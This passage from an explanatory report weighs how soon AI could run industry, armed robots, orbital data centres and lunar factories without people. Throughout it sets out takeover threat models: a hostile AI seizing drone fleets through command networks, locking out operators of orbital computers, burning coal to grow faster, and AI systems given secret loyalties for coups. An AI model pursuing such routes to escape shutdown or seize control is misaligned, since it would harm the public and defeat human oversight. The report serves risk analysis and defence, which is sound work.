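Here *s* is those tasks' share of the economy, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 1 the gain would be unlimited, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With that value, output would rise by less than 20 per cent if AI became infinitely productive at all office work, which is about a third of the economy. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of all tasks, output would rise about 3.6-fold. After that it would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 per cent.

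Binder replies that people would change jobs. If people had to do only one task in 20, everyone who had done the other 19 could help with it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. The 3.6-fold figure assumes that the output of the remaining human tasks stays the same, so Binder is right that it leaves out a large gain. The size of that gain depends on whether displaced workers, such as accountants, could learn the remaining jobs, such as repairing chip-making machines, and whether they lived close enough to do them.

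But the reply is about how fast industry could grow, not whether AI could run it without people. If an industry grew 20-fold while people still did one task in 20, AI might become more powerful, but the industry would still stop if those people all died.

Jones and Tonetti also model how weak links would affect future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, yearly growth rises only from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. The results are preliminary and rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past. When they assume half as much past automation, most of the measured advantage of machines over people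 disappears.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't speed up until the vast majority of weak links are removed. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, takes this to mean that AI's effect on total growth may look modest for a couple of decades, even if AI advances rapidly.

Total economic growth is a poor measure of AI's physical independence, though. It includes nursing, teaching and entertainment, which could grow slowly and hold down the total even while robot factories and power stations expanded quickly. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport, but an AI population could do without both. Their example of rewiring a renovated building is much more relevant, because AI would need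 to maintain wiring.

Weak links may also cause some dangers to arrive sooner. Jones points out that damaging one link in a chain can have severe effects, so someone could do great harm without any robots by using an AI that was superhuman only at software, for example to hack the financial system.

### Ores and fuel

Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle than chips. Binder finds enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's, and mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth very little. Copper is probably the most limiting metal. Ore now averages about 0.5 per cent copper. An economy five times as large would have to use ore with about 0.25 per cent, and mines would need roughly twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier.

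Oil would run short much sooner. Companies could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels, but building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas and especially coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. If the automated economy used solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead, Binder estimates that its doubling time would be closer to two years than one. An AI that didn't care about the climate could burn coal to grow faster.

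### Permission and demand

Binder's fastest scenarios assume that regulatory approval for new factories takes no time. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the real build-out, but doubts that it could prevent it. If one American state banned automated factories, companies would build them in another, and if the United States banned them, China might not. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would still have to stop every other country from obtaining the robots and the AI.

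This argument is weaker for chips than for robots. Almost any country could find land and ore for a robot factory, but very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that print them. Governments of the countries where those companies operate could slow an industrial explosion elsewhere by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking machines. They would lose this power once AI helped other countries build their own chip industries.

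People might also not want such fast growth. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. If people consumed half of what the automated economy made, the economy would double in size about every 20 months instead of every year. Their consumption would double at the same rate, and they might well be content with that or with slower growth. A hostile AI in control of the factories would not need customers and could reinvest nearly all of their output.

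A government that feared falling behind a rival could have a strong reason to allow automated factories, even if its citizens had little use for what they made. Suppose two countries start with automated industries of equal size that could grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the production of the second after two years. If instead both industries double every year but one starts two years earlier, that one will produce four times as much as the other.

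## Armed robots and who controls them

A government that builds automated factories because it fears a rival will probably want automated weapons too. An AI could therefore build a robot army itself, using mines, chip factories and robot plants it controlled, or it could gain control of robots that states had built for their own defence.

If states build the army, the AI doesn't have to be self-sufficient, because people would still do the work that keeps it running. It would need only enough robots to overpower anyone who resisted. The American armed forces, for example, have about 1.3 million people on active duty. One robot for each would be just over 1 per cent of the 100 million robots at the lower end of Lee's build-out.

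When such an army could exist depends on how fast states automate their forces and how much they leave to software. Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI is little help in predicting either. The AI would also have to gain control of weapons that people own and guard, and it might never manage that, however many robots existed.

### What drones do without a pilot

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how far armies have automated. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

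The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and steers it into the target over a radio link, which jamming can break. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes a Slovak volunteer who flew such drones for six months, found them highly susceptible to jamming and ended up "a bit disillusioned". Both sides have since added software for the last part of the flight, so that once a person picks the target, the drone follows it even if the link fails.

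The software spread quickly. In early June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. By July 2026, Trench Art reported that autonomous drones were heavily attacking Russian supply lines. The cheapest version of one Ukrainian guidance module costs $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), and manufacturers could add such modules to drones they were already making in huge numbers. Cotra thinks humanoid robots might also get good software after their bodies have been built, although a one-way drone has a much easier job than a robot that repairs power lines.

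Better guidance also makes each drone more effective. Kirichenko (2025) writes that AI raised the accuracy of small piloted attack drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. At that accuracy, the same number of drones would hit 1.6 to 2.7 times as many targets.

It is harder to say how many drones can attack without a pilot. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front. He was counting products, not drones, and some of the targeting systems that manufacturers rushed out earlier in the war didn't work well.

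Accounts also conflict over whether any drones choose their own targets. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Russian V2U drone, which Ukrainian forces intercepted in October 2025, as independently identifying and selecting targets. But Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes targets without a pilot. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

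One developer says Ukraine did this two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports his claim that in mid-2024 ten drones searched for Russian soldiers, chose them as targets and killed them without human input. Ukraine has not confirmed the test. It officially bars AI from the final stage of an interception, but that rule is hard to reconcile with drones that steer themselves into their targets. Even in his account, people decided where and when to use the drones.

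### Ground robots and larger fleets

Ukraine's defence ministry expected the country to make 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than double the number made in all of 2025 (Kakissis, 2026, *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role*). If production held that pace for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be more than four times the 2025 total. Output would be doubling at least every six months, about as fast as humanoid robot output and also from a low base.

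The robots carry ammunition, food and wounded soldiers, and some carry machine guns. In one operation, two armed robots drove into occupied villages to draw fire, which showed Ukrainian forces where to strike. The robots keep soldiers out of the most dangerous places, but the army still needs those soldiers to steer them remotely. In one hut near the front, Kakissis found six men around three computers, following one robot carrying ammunition and another carrying food and water. Others were repairing robots in a workshop nearby.

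Humanoids would currently add little to this work. The robots Kakissis saw looked like flatbed trucks the size of bumper cars, a shape that can carry heavy loads and is much less likely to fall over than a humanoid. A humanoid would be more useful for searching a building or operating equipment made for soldiers.

The United States and China also want large autonomous fleets, but there is less evidence of what their fleets can do. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that China displayed AI-powered drones at its military parade in September 2025, and that an American plan to deploy thousands of cheap drones had fallen short. The parade did not show how much the Chinese drones can do without a pilot. The American Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside piloted fighters. According to Small Wars Journal, the programme gives software more of the sensing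 and coordination, while a person still makes the final decision to use force.

| System | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack drone | Carries a camera and explosives | Steer it all the way to the target |
| Drone with AI guidance | Follows a target after losing its link | Choose the target, launch the drone |
| V2U, as Frontliner describes it | Finds and chooses targets | Launch and supply it |
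| Ukrainian ground robot | Carries supplies, wounded soldiers or a gun | Steer, load and repair it |
| American uncrewed combat jet | Senses and coordinates with other aircraft | Authorise force, maintain it |

### Whether many drones amount to an army

Besides destroying things, an army has to supply and repair its weapons, keep its units in contact with each other, and hold territory where people may resist for years.

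Most attack drones fly only once, so armies run through them quickly. In April 2025 President Putin said that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year, about 4,000 a day, and needed many more. A stock of a million attack drones is more like a store of ammunition than an army of a million soldiers. An AI that seized one would soon also need the factories that make the drones and the people who work there.

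Ground robots last longer but need constant maintenance. A mechanic in one Ukrainian workshop adapts their wheels to a mixture of clay, black soil and grass that sets like cement. For now, an army of these robots would start to break down within weeks if its mechanics left.

Communications can fail even faster. Russia lost access to the satellite internet service Starlink early in 2026, and has since relied more on networks in which drones relay signals to each other. Drones that need no link avoid this problem, but neither a person nor an AI on a distant server can redirect them. A hostile AI would have to either keep the network running or put enough intelligence on board each machine for it to operate without the network.

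Robots have made some progress at taking ground. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces recapturing territory with air and ground drones while risking fewer people. In one case, Russian soldiers trapped in a dugout wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender and showed it to a ground robot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes another prisoner, who said he saw no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

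But soldiers still had to take charge of that prisoner. An analyst at the British defence institute RUSI attributes Ukraine's improved position much more to combining drones with infantry and artillery than to the drones themselves (RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*). Even in the attacks Ukrainian planners expect in the near future, troops would still have to advance after robots cleared enemy positions.

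An AI might try to rule by threatening people from the air instead of occupying their cities. More than four years of Russian missile and drone attacks have not made Ukraine surrender, which suggests that this might not work. But Ukraine has had an army and foreign help, and humanity would have no outside ally against an AI that controlled every major arsenal.

Drones alone are therefore not an army. But an AI that gained control of a state's forces through their command system would also control the mechanics, drivers and infantry, for as long as they obeyed. Robots reduce the number of people who have to obey. If 50 operators and mechanics can do the work of 500 soldiers, only a tenth as many people could refuse.

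### Why states give software more of the decisions

Jamming is one reason to remove people from decisions, because a drone that can finish an attack alone still works when it loses its link to the operator. Another reason is speed. Tsvok told AP that Ukraine has to make decisions faster than the enemy, and that AI is a matter of survival. Ukraine is also short of soldiers.

Software already does much of the searching for targets. Tsvok says an AI tool in Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield software, detects about 70 per cent of enemy hardware in roughly 2.2 seconds. A person may still approve each attack, but someone with a few seconds to judge a target marked by software can't check much. An army could therefore have a person approve every attack while the software determined almost all of the results.

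Small Wars Journal argues that once one state uses fully autonomous weapons successfully, others will feel compelled to follow, even reluctantly. It also warns of a "flash crash", in which two automated forces escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within the next few years. The Ukrainian developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the BBC that there could be thousands of automated air-defence systems by the end of 2026, but a deputy defence minister said such a system did not exist yet (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

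These forecasts are about machines that choose targets within a mission people set. Being able to pick which truck to hit does not bring a drone closer to choosing which side to fight for. This autonomy becomes dangerous in a takeover mainly because it removes the pilots, who might have noticed that their orders had changed and refused to follow them.

### What keeps one AI from controlling them all

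Rivalry between states also protects against a single AI taking control of all their weapons. States that fear each other try to keep their weapons out of reach of each other's software, so an AI that controlled one country's drones would still face other countries' drones. Drones of many different designs are also harder to control than drones that share one design and its weaknesses, and in Ukraine alone, more than 200 companies are developing AI-enabled drones.

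Physical custody is another barrier. Soldiers keep ground robots in a fenced yard, charge them and load their ammunition. A robot with a flat battery and an empty gun is harmless, whatever its software does. Custody protects well against an AI that openly acts against its owners. It is weaker in wartime, when crews keep thousands of robots charged and loaded, and it fails if crews receive the AI's instructions as normal orders.

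Armies are also linking their systems together. Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian official, expects AI systems to merge into unified networks that speed up battlefield decisions (AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026). He predicts a "war of operating systems" within three to five years (The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). If he is right, drones from 200 companies might soon depend on one system for their orders. Allied countries that bought the same system would share its weaknesses.

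Civilian robots have less protection than military ones. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that millions of robots, including self-driving cars and household machines as well as drones, could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. It also argues that the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings, and that companies could reduce those risks by properly applying existing security practices. It recommends specialised robots over general-purpose ones because a hijacked vacuum cleaner, for example, can do very little. Commercial pressure works against this advice, since humanoid makers want one machine that can do every job.

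### Coups with robot soldiers

People could also misuse a robot army that worked as designed. In 2025 President Zelensky told the United Nations that drones would soon fight with no human involved "except the few who control AI systems" (Michigan Public, *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race*, 2025). *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what those few might do.

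Their argument starts from the fact that nobody has been able to seize or hold a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and many coups have failed because too few of them cooperated. If AI can do those jobs, a dictator will no longer need their cooperation.

Military AI could help a person or small group seize power in three ways. A head of state might have AI systems built to be loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a secret loyalty that remains after the government deploys them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning or weapons design. The proposed safeguards include making military AI obey the law, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, and dividing control so that no one person commands enough systems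 to seize power.

A comment on the post argues that such a coup would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and would have few people left to supervise those systems. The coup itself would not be an AI takeover, because people would be in charge afterwards. It might even suggest that the AI was under control, since it had won a country and handed it over.

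This argument seems right, and it means the threat could arrive even sooner. A coup needs only enough robots to control one capital and deter the rest of that country's army, far fewer than a war against several states would take. The people planning it would already have authority over the robots, so physical custody would not be an obstacle. But a government that still depends on human soldiers can't be overthrown this way, and every army in the world still depends on them.

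### RAND's robot insurgency exercises

In spring 2025, RAND began a series of exercises to see how American officials might respond if AI agents took control of machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions with 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven senior enough to count as principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as a committee of the National Security Council advising the president.

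The first half opened after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

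Players spent much of the first half arguing about who was to blame, because the possible responses conflicted. They wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help with containment if the cause was a rogue AI. They could agree on a few measures that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

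All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Private companies own most of the machines, and many come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into them. In the second half, every group wanted to counterattack but did not know how, and all asked for a way to coordinate with China. One group realised it might not have a telephone network it could trust. Two groups discussed the public's role and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect robots themselves.

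The exercises are useful evidence of what experienced officials think they would lack. They don't show that an AI could do any of this, because RAND wrote the AI's success into the scenario and nothing the players did in the first half could prevent it. The story was set only 12 to 18 months ahead, with technology much like that of 2025, so the robots were mostly vehicles and drones. Nobody tested whether a shutdown would work, or how long the AI could keep the machines running without mechanics. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with better-prepared options, which could show whether an off switch or a faster way of identifying the attacker would change what players decide.

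### Rules on autonomous weapons

American policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Small Wars Journal notes that the directive leaves unclear what counts as appropriate, especially where jamming cuts communications. The journal also points out that a software update can, within a week, greatly expand what a weapon does, while the military's rules and purchasing procedures are designed for equipment that stays much the same for years.

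Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By August 2026, three months before a major review conference, the talks had produced no binding rules. A growing number of countries want a new treaty, but the United States, China and Russia tend to resist one.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026 (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China's account of the talks said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

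Even a binding version of Bessent's rule would do little against a takeover, because a person who approves whatever the software proposes would still satisfy it. A rule on who can redirect or switch off a whole fleet would matter more. It would help if either action required several people in separate institutions, using controls that didn't depend on the AI. Such a rule would also make a coup harder, but a government might resist it for fear of losing time in a war.

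Compliance would be hard to check from outside. A drone that attacks without a live link may leave no video or operator's log, so investigators might be unable to tell whether a person chose the target. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones with the same hardware can run different software, and a country could change that software after the inspectors left.

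## Launchers, orbital computing and factories in space

People can cut the power to a data centre or lock a drone in a shed, but they can't easily reach a machine in orbit or on the Moon. Discussions of AI in space often conflate launchers, orbital computing and factories, which would help a hostile AI in different ways.

| | What it would give a hostile AI | What it would still need from Earth |
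|---|---|---|
| Launchers | Communications and observation anywhere on the ground, and a way into orbit | Rockets, fuel, launch sites and crews |
| Computers in orbit | Hardware that nobody can walk up to and switch off | New chips and satellites every few years |
| Industry that copies itself off Earth | Growth beyond Earth's land, energy and ores | The first machines, then any parts it can't make |

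### Launching from Earth

Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns most of the world's launch capacity, and in February 2026 it bought his AI company, xAI. SpaceX put 1,210 tonnes into orbit in 2023, 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The company puts its share of the world total at more than 80 per cent, so all the world's rockets carried less than about 2,800 tonnes in 2025.

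The same filing cites NASA estimates that launches historically cost an average of $18,500 per kilogram, and that the first Falcon 9 rocket cut this to about $2,700 in 2010. SpaceX hopes its new rocket, Starship, will eventually reduce the cost to $185 or less, at least 99 per cent below the historical average.

Starship is meant to carry 100 tonnes and be fully reusable. It failed three tests in a row in 2025 (Via Satellite, *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials*, 2026). It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released working satellites there (Wall, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*, 2026). By the end of November it had reached orbit twice.

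SpaceX's long-term goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it estimates would require launching about a million tonnes. That is about 450 times the mass it launched in 2025. At 100 tonnes per flight, it would take 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day. The mass SpaceX launched each year grew by about 35 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that pace it would reach a million tonnes around 2045.

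Starship could beat that trend, but regulators don't yet allow it to fly nearly often enough. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) calculates that they have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. Fully loaded, those flights would carry 14,500 tonnes a year, more than six times the 2025 total but only about 1.5 per cent of the goal.

Rockets alone would do little for an AI that people were trying to stop, because launch sites are few, easy to see and full of workers. The satellites already in orbit matter more. SpaceX's Starlink network, which had about 9,600 satellites in March 2026, can connect machines almost anywhere on Earth. Russia's loss of Starlink access early in 2026 showed how much an army can depend on a network that someone else controls. An AI that controlled such a network could command distant robots and deny communications to its opponents.

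### Computers in orbit

A solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time. SpaceX estimates that such a panel can produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as one on the ground. A data centre in orbit would also need no grid connection, land or cooling water.

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a project called Starmind. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres in size, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first one in orbit and until November 2040 to complete the constellation, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026).

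The licence is weak evidence that a million satellites are coming. SpaceX posted no bond, and the FCC accepted its plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, although SpaceX wants to put nearly all of the fleet higher. The FCC also declined to judge whether the business would work. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but SpaceX itself warned investors that its plans for orbital computing and lunar industry involve "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters.

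In June SpaceX expected to begin launching AI satellites "as early as 2028", but in August Musk told investors that the first would go up in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Wall (2026) reported in *The heart of Starmind* that the chip company Nvidia has since announced a computer for these satellites.

Google's version, Project Suncatcher, would use lasers to connect satellites carrying its own AI chips, called TPUs. Its proposed formation has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre. They have to fly that close because AI chips working on the same job exchange huge amounts of data, and laser links carry more over short distances. Google has sent 1.6 terabits per second between two transceivers on a laboratory bench, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026).

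| Project | Achieved | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Starship | Reached orbit twice and released Starlink satellites | Thousands of launches a year |
| Starcloud, an American start-up | Trained a small language model in orbit on an Nvidia H100 chip | Much larger orbital data centres |
| Starmind | Obtained a licence | Up to a million satellites, the first in 2027 or 2028 |
| Suncatcher | Tested chips and a laser link on the ground | A formation of 81 satellites |

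*Space-CIM* (2026) lists the first use of an H100 in space as one of the field's milestones. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so SpaceX's goal is equivalent to launching about 140 million H100s every year.

### Heat, radiation and repair

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away, but a satellite can only radiate it into space from panels:

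heat radiated = ε × σ × area × T⁴

Here ε is how well the surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good radiator), σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in kelvins. A panel at 27°C radiates about 410 watts per square metre from each side. To get rid of 100 kilowatts, a satellite would need about 120 square metres of panel radiating from both sides, plus somewhat more to offset the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and Earth. Hotter panels can be much smaller, because each square metre radiates almost twice as much at 77°C as at 27°C.

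The solar array for the same satellite would be more than twice as large as the radiator, about 290 square metres if its cells were 25 per cent efficient. Cooling in orbit is therefore possible, but weight is a problem. SpaceX's plan assumes more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite. At two kilograms per square metre, the array and radiator, which together cover 410 square metres, would weigh 820 kilograms, leaving 180 kilograms of that tonne for the computers, frame and engines. Engineers could make the panels thinner or build solar cells, chips and radiators into the same panel, as the 2026 reduced-mass design does.

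Radiation is a fairly manageable problem for computers in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports tests in which Google fired a proton beam at a TPU and its server to imitate conditions in orbit. Behind shielding, a satellite would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year. The TPU's memory was its most sensitive part. The server's processor crashed or restarted about once per 450 rad, and its main memory caused a crash about once per 400 rad.

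At those rates, each server would crash about once every 17 months, and a fleet of 10,000 would have about 19 crashes a day. Crashes would hardly matter if each server were answering separate questions, but they would matter more in training, where thousands of chips work in step and one failure can interrupt them all. Google thinks the error rate is probably acceptable for running a finished model but wants more research on training. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including memory that corrects its own errors, duplicate calculations and regular saving of progress.

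Nobody can replace a broken part in orbit, however. SpaceX plans to test them thoroughly before launch and to move work to other satellites when chips fail. The fleet would keep running but gradually shrink. Google aims for satellites that last five years. An operator would have to replace a fifth of such a fleet every year to maintain its size.

The replacement chips would come from the same factories that supply data centres on the ground. SpaceX's two Memphis data centres, which it believes are the largest for AI training, together provide about one gigawatt. Its goal implies making a hundred times as much hardware every year. The company hopes to get the chips from Terafab, a project with Tesla and Intel, but by June the partners had not settled any specific projects, deadlines or spending.

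An AI running in orbit would therefore gain time, perhaps several years, in which people couldn't simply cut its power. The operator could still send a shutdown command, if the AI had not locked the operator out. Governments could stop launches of replacement satellites and wait for those in orbit to fail. They could also try to cut the AI's links to the ground, though this would be difficult with Starlink, which has more than ten million subscribers. Several countries have destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests, but doing this to thousands of large satellites would fill the orbits with debris.

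### Designs for factories that copy themselves

Orbital computers would depend on supplies from Earth unless those supplies could be made elsewhere. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, focusing mostly on the Moon because its soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium. An important measure of any self-copying industrial system is closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make.

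In 1980 a NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a lunar factory that would start from a 100-tonne seed and make the equivalent of another seed in a year. Robots would melt the soil into paving, dig up more soil and extract useful elements from it with acid. Other machines would cast parts from metal and molten rock and assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. The study estimated that the factory could supply 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed to copy itself, a share known as closure. The rest would be light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings, which the study called "vitamins" and expected to send from Earth. If the factory doubled every year, it would be more than 1,000 times its original size after ten years.

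Philip Metzger and three co-authors proposed a smaller start in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). Their first machines could not copy themselves. They would make simple equipment from lunar material under remote control from Earth. Each generation of equipment would make a more advanced one, and after about 20 years the industry would need nothing from Earth. Landing a total of 12 tonnes would be enough to build an industry with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes and using faster machines would produce up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Metzger and his colleagues calculated that within a few more decades the industry could have millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States.

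The first case involves fewer than four doublings in 20 years, and the second about ten. The difference comes largely from the assumed speed of manufacturing, which nobody has measured on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues described their modelling as simple and called for further analysis.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, works on closure, the ability of a machine to make all its own parts. He looks for the shortest list of materials that would allow this, and considers motors and electronics the most important parts. His group has 3D-printed parts of electric motors. His system would import salt from Earth for its chemical processes but would recycle it. Ellery calculates that, starting from one machine, if each machine made two copies per generation, there would be more than 1.5 million machines after 13 generations. The calculation doesn't depend on the first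 machine's mass or include how long a generation would take.

To avoid building a chip factory on the Moon, Ellery proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, the glass components that early computers used. Tubes might be good enough to control a digging machine, but they could not run a modern AI. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, and replacing each with a one-gram tube would take 80,000 tonnes of tubes. A lunar industry that had to support an AI population without help from Earth would therefore need to make chips, which is the hardest problem for these designs.

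### What people have made from lunar soil

Experiments have covered only a few of the necessary steps, and most have used simulated lunar soil because real samples are scarce. In 1986 the engineer T. D. Lin made a small piece of concrete with 40 grams of soil from the Apollo missions. In 2024 Chinese researchers heated soil from the Chang'e-5 mission and obtained water at a rate of 51 to 76 kilograms per tonne of soil.

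Work with simulated soil has gone further. In a 2020 experiment, Beth Lomax and colleagues at the University of Glasgow extracted 96 per cent of the oxygen in the soil, leaving a mixture of metal alloys. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells and wire from simulated soil.

In 2025 a team led by Felix Lang at the University of Potsdam made solar cells on glass melted from simulated moon dust. The glass accounts for about 99 per cent of each cell's weight, but the thin layer that turns light into electricity uses ingredients from Earth. A factory that ran out of those ingredients couldn't make any more cells.

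All these experiments took place in laboratories on Earth, with people preparing the material and running the equipment. They show that the chemistry works, but not that machines could dig, refine, cast and assemble for a year, and then repair themselves, in vacuum and abrasive dust and through nights that last two weeks at most places on the Moon.

### How much a lunar industry would have to import

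Suppose that a 100-tonne seed like NASA's really did double every year. The time it would take to reach a million tonnes is:

years = log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 13.3

If closure is 95 per cent, the other 5 per cent of everything the industry adds must come from Earth:

imports = (1 − closure) × mass added = 0.05 × 1,000,000 ≈ 50,000 tonnes

That is almost 23 years of SpaceX launches at the 2025 rate. Half of the growth happens in the last doubling, so the industry would need about 25,000 tonnes of imports in the final year alone, 11 times what SpaceX launched in 2025.

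If the rockets can't keep up, the industry stops doubling. From then on it can add only a fixed amount each year:

most growth per year = yearly imports ÷ (1 − closure)

The table shows how this would delay the millionth tonne. SpaceX's figures are for low Earth orbit, and landing cargo on the Moon is much harder. A Starship would have to refuel in orbit from several other Starships, which SpaceX had not yet demonstrated as of June. The second row assumes that each landing takes ten launches.

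| Yearly deliveries to the Moon | Most growth per year at 95% closure | Years to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,213 tonnes, as much as SpaceX put in orbit in 2025 | 44,000 tonnes | 30 |
| 1,450 tonnes, from 145 Starship launches with ten per landing | 29,000 tonnes | 42 |
| 14,500 tonnes, if all 145 Starships could land full | 290,000 tonnes | 14 |

Better closure would help as much as more rockets. In the second case, raising closure from 95 to 99 per cent would cut the time from 42 years to about 16. Cost would be a smaller obstacle. Sending 50,000 tonnes to orbit would cost $135 billion at $2,700 per kilogram, or about $9 billion at the $185 SpaceX hopes to reach. Landing it on the Moon would cost several times more.

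A million tonnes is also less than it sounds. The world's steel mills produce that much in about five hours.

### Whether space changes the threat

An AI that wanted to expand quickly would do better to start on Earth, which already has mines, power stations, chip factories and billions of tonnes of equipment. Binder calculates that automated industry on Earth could double in about a year. Lunar industry that started smaller and doubled at the same rate would stay behind until Earth's industry ran into limits on land, energy or waste heat. To make the lunar industry independent, the AI would also have to automate chip-making, which would be easier on Earth, where it could start with working factories. An AI able to do all this on the Moon would probably have become self-sufficient on Earth first.

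However, people may build some of this infrastructure before any AI tries to take control. SpaceX's plans include manufacturing on the Moon, asteroid mining and an electromagnetic launcher that would send cargo off the lunar surface without rockets. Lunar factories would have to run with few or no people from the start, because keeping a technician there would be extremely expensive. Companies would therefore have to develop machines that maintain each other without human help, and an AI population on Earth would need the same capability.

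Profit alone may not move much computing into orbit soon. In the four independent estimates that Canales reviewed, orbital computing costs from about one and a half times to more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. SpaceX argues that power shortages on Earth will make orbit attractive, but it also says it got the first part of its second Memphis data centre running in 91 days. Companies that can build that fast on the ground have less reason to pay extra for orbit. Local opposition to data centres or a large fall in launch costs could change that.

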